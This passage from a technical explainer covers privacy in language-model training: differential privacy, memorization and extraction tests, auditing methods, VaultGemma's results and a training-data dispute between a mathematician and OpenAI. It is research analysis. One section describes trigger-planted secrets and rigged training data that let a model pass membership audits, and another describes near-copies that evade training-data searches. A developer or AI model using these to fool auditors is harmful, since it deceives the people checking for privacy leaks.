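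No developer appears to have released a model larger than VaultGemma pretrained this way since. Sinha's *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (June 2026) still presented VaultGemma as the proof that the method works at production scale.

The developers ran the usual 50-token extraction test on about a million training passages. They found no memorization, even when they counted outputs that differed from the training text by up to 10%. Every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorized a detectable amount.

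Diwan, Wang and Alabi replied in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that a random sample consists mostly of passages that appear once, which models rarely memorize anyway. They ran nearly the same test on 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mixture of data, and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%.

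These results don't contradict the guarantee, which allows much more leakage for repeated text. They may also overstate how much VaultGemma memorized. Diwan and colleagues could not confirm that the passages were in its training data, and *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that researchers need to compare such completions with those for similar text from outside the training data. But in one case VaultGemma produced the last 20 characters of a SHA-1 hash, a 40-character string that looks random. Nobody could guess those characters, so the model must have memorized them.

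Privacy cost VaultGemma a good deal of capability. The technical report compares it with a similar model trained without differential privacy and with GPT-2, from 2019:

| Benchmark (% correct) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |

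Sinha and McKenna put the gap at roughly five years of progress. It is widest for general knowledge, probably because the training procedure treats a fact that appears in only a few documents much like a private record.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that private models tend to state falsehoods where they lack facts. They asked models to write encyclopedia articles on scientific topics and checked each claim against Wikipedia. About 40% of the private model VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50% of the non-private Gemma 3's. GPT-2 did as well as VaultGemma, even though Wikipedia's articles on these topics were written after GPT-2 was trained.

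Private fine-tuning reduced accuracy less. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on recent Wikipedia articles. On articles about AI, 37.7% of the fine-tuned model's claims were correct without differential privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The original model, which had never seen the articles, got 32.9%, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 seems to have taught it almost nothing about these subjects.

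In a smaller experiment, they trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without noise, the model learned facts it had seen 15 times, once in each pass through the data. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none, even those it had seen 900 times. This would be good news for the clinic, since the identifiers are also arbitrary facts. VaultGemma, however, memorized repeated text at a lower ε, probably because its very large batches diluted the noise.

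### Records nobody knew were there

One advantage of differential privacy in cases of accidental ingestion is that the developer doesn't have to find the confidential records, or even suspect that they exist, because the guarantee covers every record equally. If the clinic's company had fine-tuned its model with differential privacy at ε = 2, with each row as a separate example, the guarantee would have covered all 1,000 patients from the start, even though nobody knew the folder was the wrong one.

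But leaked data often exists in several places. The Brazilian lender's key that Ayrey traced had about 18 copies in circulation. If a training set included all of them in separate sequences, the group limit at ε = 2 would be e³⁶, which is too large to be useful in practice. Removing exact duplicates before training helps, but it misses an account number that appears in 18 different emails. Protection for each person would cover those emails only if the company knew they concerned the same customer, which is unlikely if it didn't know it had the data. An agent that opens the same file in hundreds of training sessions could create the same problem.

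Private training also can't protect data the model has already learned from in earlier, non-private training. *VaultGemma* warns that private fine-tuning doesn't erase what a model memorized in pretraining, and that calling the result "private" can create a false sense of security. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, tested this on Pythia 1B. After private fine-tuning by most methods, the model could still reproduce more than 460 passages from its pretraining data, and about 430 after the method that reduced the number most. The clinic's company would have to go back to the model from before the mistake and fine-tune it again.

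### Whether practical epsilons mean anything

Critics object that the guarantees developers can achieve in practice are often too weak to be reassuring. Many researchers fine-tune at ε = 8, which could let someone with a 1% suspicion that a record was in the training data become 97% sure. Ertan and van Dijk (2026) say in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* that standard accounting gives ε values far above 10 for realistic training over several passes.

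They also proved that, under the usual assumptions, training can't combine low noise with strong privacy. If training makes one pass through the data in *M* steps, σ must be at least 1/√(2 ln M), or a worst-case attacker can detect a record with substantial accuracy. For 10,000 steps, the threshold is 0.23. Below it, the attacker can get both the false-positive and false-negative rates down to about 27%. A million steps lowers the threshold only to 0.19, and in their experiments noise at that level reduced accuracy considerably. VaultGemma's σ of 0.61 is above the threshold, but that much noise made the model less capable.

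Marek and colleagues measured leakage directly with membership attacks. At ε = 8, the strongest attack had an average AUC of 0.73 on data unlike the model's pretraining data and 0.78 on similar data. Without differential privacy, the attack was almost perfect. The researchers recommend an ε below 0.1 for sensitive data. Their figures are rough, though, because at ε = 0.1 the attack's AUC was 0.61 to 0.64, and the guarantee allows at most about 0.525. Either the training did not deliver the stated guarantee or the tests exaggerated the leakage, perhaps because the researchers reported the best of several attack settings.

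Defenders reply that the bound assumes an attacker much stronger than any real one. Annamalai and colleagues explain that the analysis of DP-SGD assumes an attacker who sees the model after every training step, though developers usually release only the final version. Most attackers don't have even that version. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that DP-SGD protects against someone who holds the weights, while a deployed model exposes only its outputs. Ertan and van Dijk attribute their own result to the worst-case assumptions rather than to the algorithm.

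Observed leakage tends to be far below the bound. At ε = 8 the guarantee would permit an almost perfect membership attack, but when Marek and colleagues used the public base model as the reference, the attack's average AUC was between 0.51 and 0.55. A large ε also limits some harms more than others. Multiplying the one-in-a-billion chance of guessing a patient's identifier by 2,981 gives only about three in a million.

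In the patient's case, this reply removes much of the view's appeal. At ε = 8, the proven limit allows an insurer to become nearly certain of the diagnosis, so the patient's protection depends on known attacks failing, and a better attack could succeed. The reported ε may also be too low. Ertan and van Dijk note that most developers shuffle their data into batches but calculate ε as if they had drawn each batch independently, which can make training look more private than it is. VaultGemma's developers sampled their batches in a way that largely avoids this problem. Programming errors can also break the guarantee, so researchers audit private training too.

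## Whether the measures agree with one another

Few auditors have the resources to run every test described so far, and it would be much less work to run one and infer the rest. An auditor might, for example, take a small ε as proof that nobody can extract a patient's identifier, or a failed membership test as proof that extraction would fail too. Che and colleagues worked out which of these inferences are sound. A small ε limits both counterfactual memorization and extraction, but it limits extraction only if the secret was hard to guess in the first place. Extraction and the loss-based scores that auditors normally use to measure memorization do not reliably predict each other.

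### What epsilon rules out

Suppose an auditor measures counterfactual memorization with a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a model gives to the right token, and that the score averages *a* in models trained with a record and *b* in models trained without it. Under pure differential privacy, where δ is zero, *a* can be at most e^ε × *b*. The same rule applies to the shortfall from a perfect score, so 1 − *b* can be at most e^ε × (1 − *a*). The gap between *a* and *b* is widest when both limits hold exactly, which gives:

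largest possible a − b = (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1) = tanh(ε/2)

At ε = 2, the largest possible rise is 0.76, from 0.12 to 0.88. At ε = 8, the limit is 0.9993, which rules out almost nothing. This limit doesn't apply to the loss itself, because the loss can grow without bound.

For extraction, the limit depends on the secret's min-entropy, *H*. If the likeliest value of the secret has probability *p*, given everything the attacker already knows, then *H* is −log₂ *p* bits. An attacker who makes *m* guesses without access to the model succeeds at most *m* × 2^−H of the time. Differential privacy lets access to the model multiply that chance by at most e^ε. To keep the result at or below an acceptable risk *t*, which can be at most one half, it is enough that:

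H ≥ ε × log₂ e + log₂(m/t)

The attacker can send the model any number of prompts, but has to finish with a list of *m* guesses. In practice δ is slightly above zero, which raises either limit by at most δ.

### The identifier and the diagnosis

Suppose the clinic wants an attacker who gets one guess at a patient's identifier to have at most a 1% chance of being right. The second term of the formula is log₂(100), or 6.6 bits. A random nine-digit identifier has 29.9 bits of min-entropy, which leaves 23.3 bits for the first term. Dividing by log₂ e, which is about 1.44, shows that the guarantee protects the identifier up to an ε of about 16. If the attacker can check 1,000 guesses somewhere else, the limit on ε drops to about 9.

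At ε = 16 the cap on counterfactual memorization is 0.9999998. The guarantee is worthless for hiding membership, because it would allow an attacker to be virtually certain that the patient was in the file. But it still protects her identifier from a single guess, so an auditor who looked only at the cap would be wrong to dismiss the guarantee entirely.

The diagnosis has at most 1 bit of min-entropy, but the formula requires 6.6 bits even when ε is zero. Accepting more risk doesn't help, because with *t* at one half the requirement is 1 + 1.44ε bits, which exceeds 1 bit for any positive ε.

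A stranger can answer "no" for everyone and usually be right, whatever the company does to the model, so this isn't a defect in private training. For the diagnosis, the useful limit is on how much the model improves an outsider's guess, as the census statisticians recommend. At ε = 0.1, an insurer's estimate of the chance that a patient has the disease could rise from 10% to at most 12%.

Guessable secrets also undermine audits that rely on planted canaries. Che and colleagues planted secrets in Pythia 410M, a model with 410 million weights, and trained it privately at ε = 4. With one guess and an acceptable risk of 10%, the formula sets the threshold at 9.1 bits. Guesses from the original model, which had never seen the secrets, were right 32% of the time for those below the threshold and for none of the 39 above it. An auditor who extracted an easily guessed canary would therefore have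 no evidence against the company's privacy claim.

### Why detection and extraction come apart

*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) explains why membership tests and extraction tests disagree. Extraction depends on how probable the secret is under the model, while membership inference depends on how much training raised that probability. Suppose training raises the probability of a patient's identifier from one in a billion to one in a million. A thousandfold rise would usually be strong evidence that the model trained on the identifier, but an attacker would still need about 693,000 queries for an even chance of seeing it. A line from a nursery rhyme may be easy to extract but hard to test for membership, because a model may produce it readily whether or not a particular copy was in its training data.

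On a fine-tuned GPT-2, Liu, Evans and Xiong found that two membership scores, the raw loss and Min-k%, tracked the chance of extraction more closely than scores corrected with zlib or a reference model. The corrections improve a membership test but remove information about how easily the text can be extracted. An auditor who can't run extraction attacks should therefore use the raw loss to judge extraction risk and the corrected loss to judge membership.

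The same authors also argue that differential privacy doesn't control extraction. Their proof compares upper limits on the two kinds of attack, which is weaker than showing a model that leaks. Che and colleagues narrow the claim by proving that if a differentially private model leaks something above the risk level, it must be something guessable. The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as harm. Printing what a stranger already knew doesn't harm a patient, but a publisher may still object when a model prints a famous passage, even if anyone could have guessed it.

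Ordinary training can produce records that are detectable but not extractable. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025), by Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, reports large experiments with the LiRA attack. Of the 1,000 texts the attack flagged most confidently in one model, 713 were in the training data. Extracting even the easiest of them would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. That model had only 140 million weights and was trained for one pass over its data, so the clinic can't assume its own records are as hard to extract after several passes of fine-tuning.

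Even the order in which a model seems to memorize texts depends on the measure. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) applied three definitions to the same training run and found contradictory results about which texts the model memorized first, and when. The first definition counts a text as memorized once its loss falls below a fixed threshold. The second is counterfactual memorization. The third, contextual memorization, is stricter and counts only what goes beyond the best prediction a model could make from knowing the language. A fixed threshold ignores how predictable a text is, so it would probably flag the standard wording of the clinic's rows before the identifiers.

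### Two extreme cases

Che and colleagues proved that the gap between loss-based scores and extraction can be very wide in both directions.

To get a record that is memorized but not extractable, they designed a model that hides the right answer among decoys. In the clinic's case, such a model would narrow each digit of an identifier from ten possibilities to two and treat the two as equally likely. The probability of each correct digit would rise from 0.1 to 0.5, and the loss on the whole number would fall from 29.9 bits to 9, which a loss-based test would notice. But the attacker would face 2⁹, or 512, equally likely numbers, with nothing in the model to help choose among them. One guess would succeed 0.2% of the time. (If the clinic's appointment system let the attacker check all 512, this protection would disappear.)

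The opposite case is a model that behaves exactly as if it had never seen the record, except that one unusual prompt, the trigger, makes it output the secret verbatim. Loss-based tests use the probabilities the model assigns to the record's own text, which doesn't contain the trigger, so the record's counterfactual memorization is zero on every such score.

### What happened in real language models

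The measures mostly agreed when Che and colleagues trained models in the ordinary way on plain text. They inserted secrets five to eight times in the training data of Pythia 1.4B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, and recovered 92% to 100% of them by prompting with the text that preceded each secret. The loss-based scores also detected plainly inserted records. When Che and colleagues trained Pythia 410M privately, they found no measurable memorization and no extraction at any ε up to 16, even with eight copies. At most of these settings, the privacy guarantee would have allowed far more leakage.

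To produce the trigger case, the researchers had to plant copies of each secret after a trigger phrase in the training data and leave out the original record. They then fine-tuned the two larger models as usual. Prompting with the words that precede the secret in the record recovered essentially nothing. They also built a version without training, in which a small program in front of an unmodified model returns the secret when someone types the trigger.

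| Case | Secrets recovered with the trigger | Secrets found by the best simple membership test | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigged data, secret of 1–2 tokens | 98–100% | 8–23% | 1.00 |
| Rigged data, secret of 16 tokens | 98–100% | 94–98% | 1.00 |
| Unmodified model behind a lookup program | 100% | No better than chance | 0.50 |

The simple tests used a false-positive rate of 5%, and each figure is based on only 48 planted secrets. Training left a trace even when the data was rigged, and LiRA detected it every time. The simple tests missed most short secrets but found most long ones, because a model trained on a long secret also learns which of the secret's tokens follow one another, with or without the trigger. Only the lookup program, which isn't a trained model in any useful sense, escaped every membership test.

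The decoy case also required special data. Che and colleagues wrote the decoys into the training set of Pythia 410M so that each secret was one of 256 equally likely endings. A loss-based test detected the secrets perfectly, but a list of 16 guesses contained the right ending in only one trial out of 16. Nobody has shown that ordinary data produces this pattern.

The clinic's file got into training by accident, so nobody had a reason to hide it behind a trigger. The trigger case is mainly a concern with companies that want to pass an audit. Such a company would need to control the training run or how it serves the model, because training on the plain record as well makes the loss-based scores rise again. A milder version could still happen by chance if the model learned a patient's identifier from an invoice, where different words come before it. An auditor who tested only the rows of the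 clinic's file might then miss the identifier.

### Completing text that was removed

All these measures assume that the auditor knows what the record is and where its copies are. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested what happens when that assumption fails. They trained models from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens and collected every 50-token document opening that a model could finish correctly from the first 25 tokens. A model with 1.6 billion weights could finish about 152,000 of these passages. The researchers then deleted all exact copies of the passages and trained a new model on the remaining data. The new model still completed as many as 40% of the deleted passages.

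The researchers searched the original data for a random sample of these survivors and found near-copies of every one. Many came from websites that use one template for thousands of pages, such as a family-history site that repeats the same sentences for each surname. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment on OLMo 2 1B, also found that much of what the model could complete was boilerplate, especially software licences. A much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a target passage, removed nearly a third of the training data, but about 1% of the passages still survived. Most of these were patterns that a model can continue without having seen them, such as counting in Roman numerals.

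A company that deletes a record and retrains therefore can't promise that the new model will never output it. A model's ability to complete a passage also doesn't prove that the exact passage was in its training data. This doubt hardly applies to the clinic's identifiers, since no pattern would lead a model to produce nine random digits that weren't in its training data.

A dishonest developer could use near-copies to evade a search of the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues took recent texts that the models were very unlikely to have seen and trained the models on up to 2,000 garbled versions of each. In some of these experiments, random tokens replaced about half of the text. Even a model with half a billion weights learned to reproduce the original exactly. An auditor who searched that training data for the text would have found no exact copy.

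### Near-copies

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much an altered copy adds to memorization. They planted artificial passages of 100 tokens in a collection of books, each passage once exactly and nine times with alterations, and continued training four existing models on the books. They calculated how many exact copies would have made each passage equally easy for a membership test to detect. An altered copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced counted for 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced counted for 0.13 to 0.19. A copy with one random token inserted after every 20 counted for 0.83.

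The models retained wording much more than meaning. Each paraphrase by another language model added only 0.13 to 0.34 times as much to retention as an exact copy did, and the paraphrases that kept the most original words added the most. Because one exact copy was always present, the experiment doesn't show how much a model would retain from altered copies alone.

Standard cleaning leaves many near-copies in training data. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a large public training set whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. They looked at passages with about 1,000 exact copies each and estimated that a typical one had another 4,000 copies with 14 or fewer edits. Some developers also delete any run of 50 tokens that appears more than once, but about 2,500 near-copies of each passage, with up to 20 edits, would remain even then.

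*AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026), Imperial College London's own account of the study, applies the finding to office work. In its example, members of a team each ask a chatbot for help with a different document about one confidential project. The researchers didn't test conversations like these, and their results on paraphrases suggest that documents with only a subject in common would add little to the risk. The risk is greater if everyone pastes in the same paragraph or table of prices.

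The rows of the clinic's file look alike, but this does little harm because one patient's row doesn't contain another's identifier. A second document about the same patient, such as a referral letter that gives her identifier and diagnosis in a different layout, is more dangerous. If the company deleted her row and retrained, it could truthfully report that the row was gone, but the new model might still reproduce her identifier from the letter. Under differential privacy, the letter counts as a second copy, which halves the largest ε that protects her identifier from a single guess, from about 16 to about 8.

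## Whether retention can be bounded after training is over

The clinic's company fine-tuned its model without differential privacy, which would have provably limited what the model retained from the file, and the company can't add that guarantee now. It still has the finished model and may have logs and saved copies from the training run. Tests on the model give lower bounds on what it retained. The few useful upper bounds come from records of the run, so they depend on what the company kept.

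### From a successful attack to a lower bound on epsilon

Differential privacy caps the true-positive rate of any membership attack at e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. A successful attack therefore rules out small values of ε:

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate)

Suppose an attack detects 10% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Ignoring δ, ε must be at least ln 100, or about 4.6, so a developer's promise of ε = 2 would be false. Such mistakes are common. Annamalai and colleagues mention that most implementations of one privacy method, the sparse vector technique, turned out not to be private at all. For a model like the clinic's, which came with no promise, the figure still means that the training leaked at least as much as a private procedure with that ε could.

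The auditor has to estimate both rates from a limited number of trials, which weakens the bound. In the traditional method, the auditor picks one canary and trains the model many times with it and many times without it. Suppose the attack flags the canary in 100 of 1,000 runs that included it and in 1 of 1,000 runs that didn't. The measured ratio is 100, but with only one false alarm, the true false-positive rate could be above 0.5%. Allowing for the uncertainty in both rates, the auditor can claim with 95% confidence only that ε is at least about 2.7. This test requires 2,000 training runs, which is impractical for nearly all language models.

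### Auditing with one training run

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) uses many canaries in a single training run instead of many runs. The auditor prepares, say, 1,000 canaries and flips a coin for each one to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor scores every canary by how well the model predicts it. The auditor guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were in the data and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and makes no guess about those in the middle. The auditor then counts how many guesses match the coin flips.

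If the training satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, each guess is right with a probability of at most e^ε / (e^ε + 1), whatever attack the auditor uses. That limit is 73% at ε = 1, 88% at ε = 2 and 98% at ε = 4. Steinke and colleagues prove that the number of correct guesses is no more likely to reach any given total than the number of heads in as many independent tosses of a coin that lands heads with the limiting probability. So if 95 of 100 guesses are right, ε is at least 2.2 with 95% confidence. Even 100 out of 100 would only show that ε is at least 3.5. A one-run audit with few guesses therefore can't establish a large lower bound on ε, however much the model leaks.

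Steinke and colleagues tested their method on an image-recognition model trained with DP-SGD and obtained a lower bound of 1.8 on ε, while the proof gave an upper bound of 4. The true ε could lie anywhere between the two. The auditor could see the weights after every training step, and the canaries lowered the model's accuracy by less than 5%. Some of the gap probably comes from the method itself. According to *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025), the method's lower bound stays below the true ε even when the audited procedure only adds bell-curve noise to a result and the settings are carefully chosen.

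The choice of canary matters as much as the statistics. In 2025, Ashwinee Panda and colleagues designed canaries for language models with secrets made from tokens that appear nowhere else in the training data. On a Qwen model with half a billion weights, an attack detected 49.6% of these canaries at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 4.2% for an earlier design. By the formula above, these rates give lower bounds on ε of 3.9 and 1.4, so an auditor using only the earlier design would have reported much less leakage. For a model trained with differential privacy at ε = 4, the new canaries gave a lower bound of about 1.

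These figures also apply to the canaries, not the patients. Differential privacy has to hold for any record that could be inserted, however unusual, so an unusual canary is a fair test of the guarantee. But such a canary may exaggerate the risk to a patient whose record looks like the other 999.

Annamalai and colleagues seem too generous when they write that an audit that finds no violation can assure clients of the guarantee at a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. The 95% is the chance that the audit will not wrongly reject a sound procedure, and it doesn't measure how often the audit misses a faulty one. They note that an audit that approved everything would meet their formal definition of correctness, so they also want audits to be tight, meaning that the lower bound comes close to the true value. A tight audit would nearly supply an upper bound too, but they conclude that efficient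 and tight audits of DP-SGD are still far out of reach.

The coin flips must happen before training, so this method can't be used for most accidents. The clinic's random identifiers are an exception, because an auditor can draw 1,000 new nine-digit numbers to stand in for the canaries that a coin flip would have left out. Cebere and colleagues mention an existing audit of language models that does the same with cryptographic hashes. This would give a valid lower bound on retention of the identifiers, but the method doesn't work for the diagnoses.

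### Auditing with no training run

Cebere and colleagues' zero-run audit is meant for data like the diagnoses, which nobody randomized. The auditor needs one set of records that were certainly in the training data and another that certainly weren't, and has to establish which are which without relying on the attack. The first set could be the clinic's 1,000 rows, if the logs confirm that the training program processed them, and the second could be the rows of patients who registered after somebody copied the folder.

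To correct for differences between the two groups, a separate classifier estimates from content alone how likely each record is to be a member. If the estimate is 50%, the auditor keeps the attack's guess about that record. If it is 80%, the odds of membership are already four to one without the audited model, so the auditor keeps the guess with a probability of one in four. At 99%, the auditor keeps about one guess in 99. The auditor then counts the correct guesses that remain, much as in a one-run audit.

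In one test, Cebere and colleagues fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia articles and used passages generated by a second GPT-2 as the non-members. They report leakage as μ, the number of standard deviations between two bell curves that would be equally hard to tell apart:

| Passes through the training text | Lower bound on μ | Result without the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
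| 75 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| 150 | 0.67 | 1.86 |

A μ of 0.67 would allow a membership attack with an AUC of about 0.68. The uncorrected results are much higher because they also include the difference between human and generated prose. After the correction, the leakage still grows with every further stretch of training. The two sets of passages stayed the same throughout, so the growth must come from the model.

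The audit fails when the groups have too little in common. Cebere and colleagues tried it with the Enron emails as members and spam as non-members, a pairing from earlier research on extraction. The classifiers could separate the two almost perfectly, and the corrected lower bound fell to zero. The model may still have retained something from the emails, but the audit could not distinguish leakage from the difference between office mail and spam.

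Groups that are too similar cause the opposite problem. Cebere and colleagues give the example of wildlife cameras, which take many nearly identical pictures of the same animal. If some of these are in the training data and others serve as non-members, the model will respond to both in much the same way, and the audit may report no leakage even if the model has memorized the training pictures. The clinic would make this mistake if its non-members included later visits by patients in the file.

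Auditors also cannot prove that the classifier has found every difference between the groups. If it misses one, the audit will attribute that difference to the model, and the lower bound may be too high. Cebere and colleagues recommend publishing the classifier and the audit data so that sceptics can try to build a better classifier.

### What a failed attack can establish

Suppose an attack extracts none of the clinic's 1,000 identifiers. Statistics can turn this into a ceiling. If the attack works on a share *p* of some large collection of records, the chance that it fails on *n* of them picked at random is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* for which this chance is still 5% is:

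p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

For 1,000 records, the ceiling is about 0.3%. It applies only to similar records that nobody tested, such as those of a second clinic whose file went into the same training run. The auditor tested all of the first clinic's patients, and the attack failed every time.

Google found no memorization when it tested VaultGemma on about a million random passages, which puts the upper bound on the model's memorization rate for similar passages at about three in a million. That bound doesn't cover the repeated passages that Diwan and colleagues got the model to complete, because such passages are rare in a random sample.

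The upper bound is even less reassuring when the 1,000 failures are repeated attempts on one patient. They show with 95% confidence that a single query succeeds less than 0.3% of the time. At a rate just below that, an attacker who sent another 1,000 queries would have about a 95% chance of getting the patient's identifier. An auditor with access to token probabilities can avoid this problem by calculating the success rate from the loss.

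In every case, the upper bound applies only to the attack the auditor used. Before the repeated-word attack on ChatGPT, a low upper bound based on failed prompts would have been correct only for the older attacks, no matter how many prompts the auditor tried.

### Room in the weights

A model can't retain more than its weights can store, so its storage capacity sets a true upper bound on retention, which can be estimated without attacking the model. John Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained models on random strings, which contain no general patterns to learn, and measured how much the models had memorized once more data no longer increased the total.

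At that rate, a model with a billion weights can store 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. The clinic's 30,900 bits would take up less than a thousandth of 1% of that capacity. About 8,600 weights could hold them all, and every usable language model is far larger than that.

Capacity limits how much a model can retain from its training data as a whole. VaultGemma has a billion weights and was trained on 13 trillion tokens, which leaves room for about 0.0003 bits per token, so it cannot have memorized most of its training data. This limit might reassure a publisher who feared that a small model contained its entire archive word for word. But the figure is an average, and a model could still use 30 bits to store one patient's identifier.

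### Measuring a record's influence during training

Training changes the weights only through gradients, so a record that contributes nothing distinctive to any gradient can't leave much behind that is specific to it. Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine (2025), in *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness*, turned this idea into a score for every record at every training step:

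gradient uniqueness = gᵀ S⁻¹ g

Here *g* is the record's gradient. *S* is a matrix that summarises how strongly the other records push the weights in each direction, with a positive constant added in every direction to avoid dividing by zero.

For example, suppose a record's gradient has length 2 and the constant is 1. If 99 other records have gradients of length 1 in the same direction, *S* is 99 + 1 = 100 and the score is 4/100, or 0.04. If no other record has a gradient in that direction, *S* is 1 and the score is 4. A patient's random identifier would probably score high, because few other examples have those digits after those words. The standard layout of her row and a well-known historical date would score low.

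Abdelghafar and colleagues proved an upper bound on how much information the finished model contains about whether a record was in the training data. The bound rises with the sum of the record's scores and doesn't depend on any particular attack. They also found that the scores predicted well which passages an attacker could extract.

The proof relies on assumptions that fit the clinic's case poorly. It treats the training set as a random draw from a larger pool, with each record included or left out independently of the others, but the clinic's 1,000 rows arrived together in one folder. It also covers plain gradient descent, while developers of language models usually train with more elaborate update rules. The developer also computes only an approximation of the quantity in the proof. Because the pool is unknown, the developer uses the actual training data in its place, then uses each batch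 in place of the training data to save time. Using batches also avoids building a matrix with a row and a column for every weight. The resulting number is safer to treat as an estimate of an upper bound than as a guarantee.

The program calculates the scores during training, so a developer who planned for this needs to save only one number per record at each step. A company that didn't plan for it has to replay the run, which requires the weights from each step, the exact contents of each batch, and the training code with its settings. One copy of the weights takes 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights, so a fine-tuning run of 500 steps would need 8 terabytes. Saving fewer copies and recomputing the steps between them takes less space, but the recomputed weights may drift from the originals. The company also needs the confidential records, which it has presumably deleted. The clinic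 could lend its own copy of the file.

### Data that came too late

Dates give the most dependable upper bound on retention. If a record reached the company after the last update to a model's weights, those weights contain nothing from it. OpenAI's agent reached the Medicare portal in June 2026, so any model whose training had ended by May is free of that data. This reasoning requires no statistics, but it must account for every copy of the record, and it applies only to the weights. A model can still repeat a document it reads through a search tool or a saved conversation.

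A dispute between the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and OpenAI shows how much depends on the records that support the dates. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Buckmaster, of New York University, had been working on closely related equations with Levent Alpöge, of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. They had been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

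Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that Buckmaster dates the pair's main result to August 15 and believes rumours of it prompted OpenAI's effort. OpenAI's proof applied a smooth outside force to the fluid, an approach Buckmaster says almost nobody else was pursuing. He asked the company whether its model had trained on the Codex sessions and says it didn't answer that question. He has written that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the data and is not accusing anyone.

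OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) confirms that a rumour prompted the effort, but denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. It adds that the proofs differ significantly. The company wrote that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. A day later, in a statement quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, the company said it was "impossible" that anything Buckmaster had typed into Codex "over the last two months" had affected the system, even through training.

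The published dates are not enough to settle the matter. OpenAI had been training the model since August 28, almost two weeks after the pair's result, and switched its agents to a further trained version during the effort, which ended on September 5. So the weights were still changing after the drafts existed. The second statement would follow if OpenAI had stopped adding user data to its training sets in early July, but the quotation includes no reason for it.

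The statement also doesn't cover all of the pair's work. According to Willison's (2026) blog post *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, named after OpenAI's announcement, the pair had worked on the problem for almost a year with extensive use of Codex. Two months cover the August result but not the earlier drafts, and the statement mentions only Buckmaster's prompts, not Alpöge's.

The settings on the two accounts would be the easiest evidence to check. Live Science could not establish whether Buckmaster used Codex as a business customer or as a consumer, which may determine whether OpenAI could train on his sessions. If the settings allowed training, an investigator would need a dated list of everything used to train the version that found the proof and any earlier models it was built from, including material derived from user sessions, such as practice problems or ratings. De-identification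 removes names but leaves the mathematics, so the investigator would have to search the list for the arguments and formulas rather than Buckmaster's name. Developers can forge training logs later, so somebody outside the company should hold a dated fingerprint of the list. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation.

If the list included neither the drafts nor anything derived from them, the drafts could not have influenced the weights. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts, but these would show only what the agents were told, not what the model had learned.

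Even if the drafts were in the training data, it would be unclear whether they had helped. A similarity between the proofs would be weak evidence, because two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed the forcing approach earlier. OpenAI could retrain the model without the drafts and rerun the agents, but it estimated that a comparable effort would cost a customer $15 million, and retraining would add to that. If the retrained model also found the proof, the drafts were not necessary. A single failure would prove little, because the same agents might succeed on another attempt.

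## Whether data the model only read leaves a trace

The clinic's company trained its model to predict the patients' rows. An agent that opens a confidential file during a training session is rewarded for finishing a task, not for predicting the file. The file's text can still affect the weights if it influences what the model learns to write, if the model quotes it in its own output, or if the company later trains on the saved transcript. If the text had no such effect, the agent incidents of 2026 were little more than breaches of other people's servers.

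### What loss masking leaves out

A fine-tuning example for a chat model usually consists of an input, such as a question with a document attached, and a reply. Developers want the model to learn to write the reply, so they normally mask the input, which means that the training program computes the loss only on the reply. For an input *x* and a reply with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on:

loss = −log₂ p(y₁ given x) − log₂ p(y₂ given x and y₁) − …

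No term scores the input, but every term depends on it, and so does the gradient. Suppose a model has a single weight *w*, turns the input into a single number *x*, and gives the correct reply a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). Apart from a constant factor, a training step changes the weight like this:

new weight = old weight + step size × (1 − p) × x

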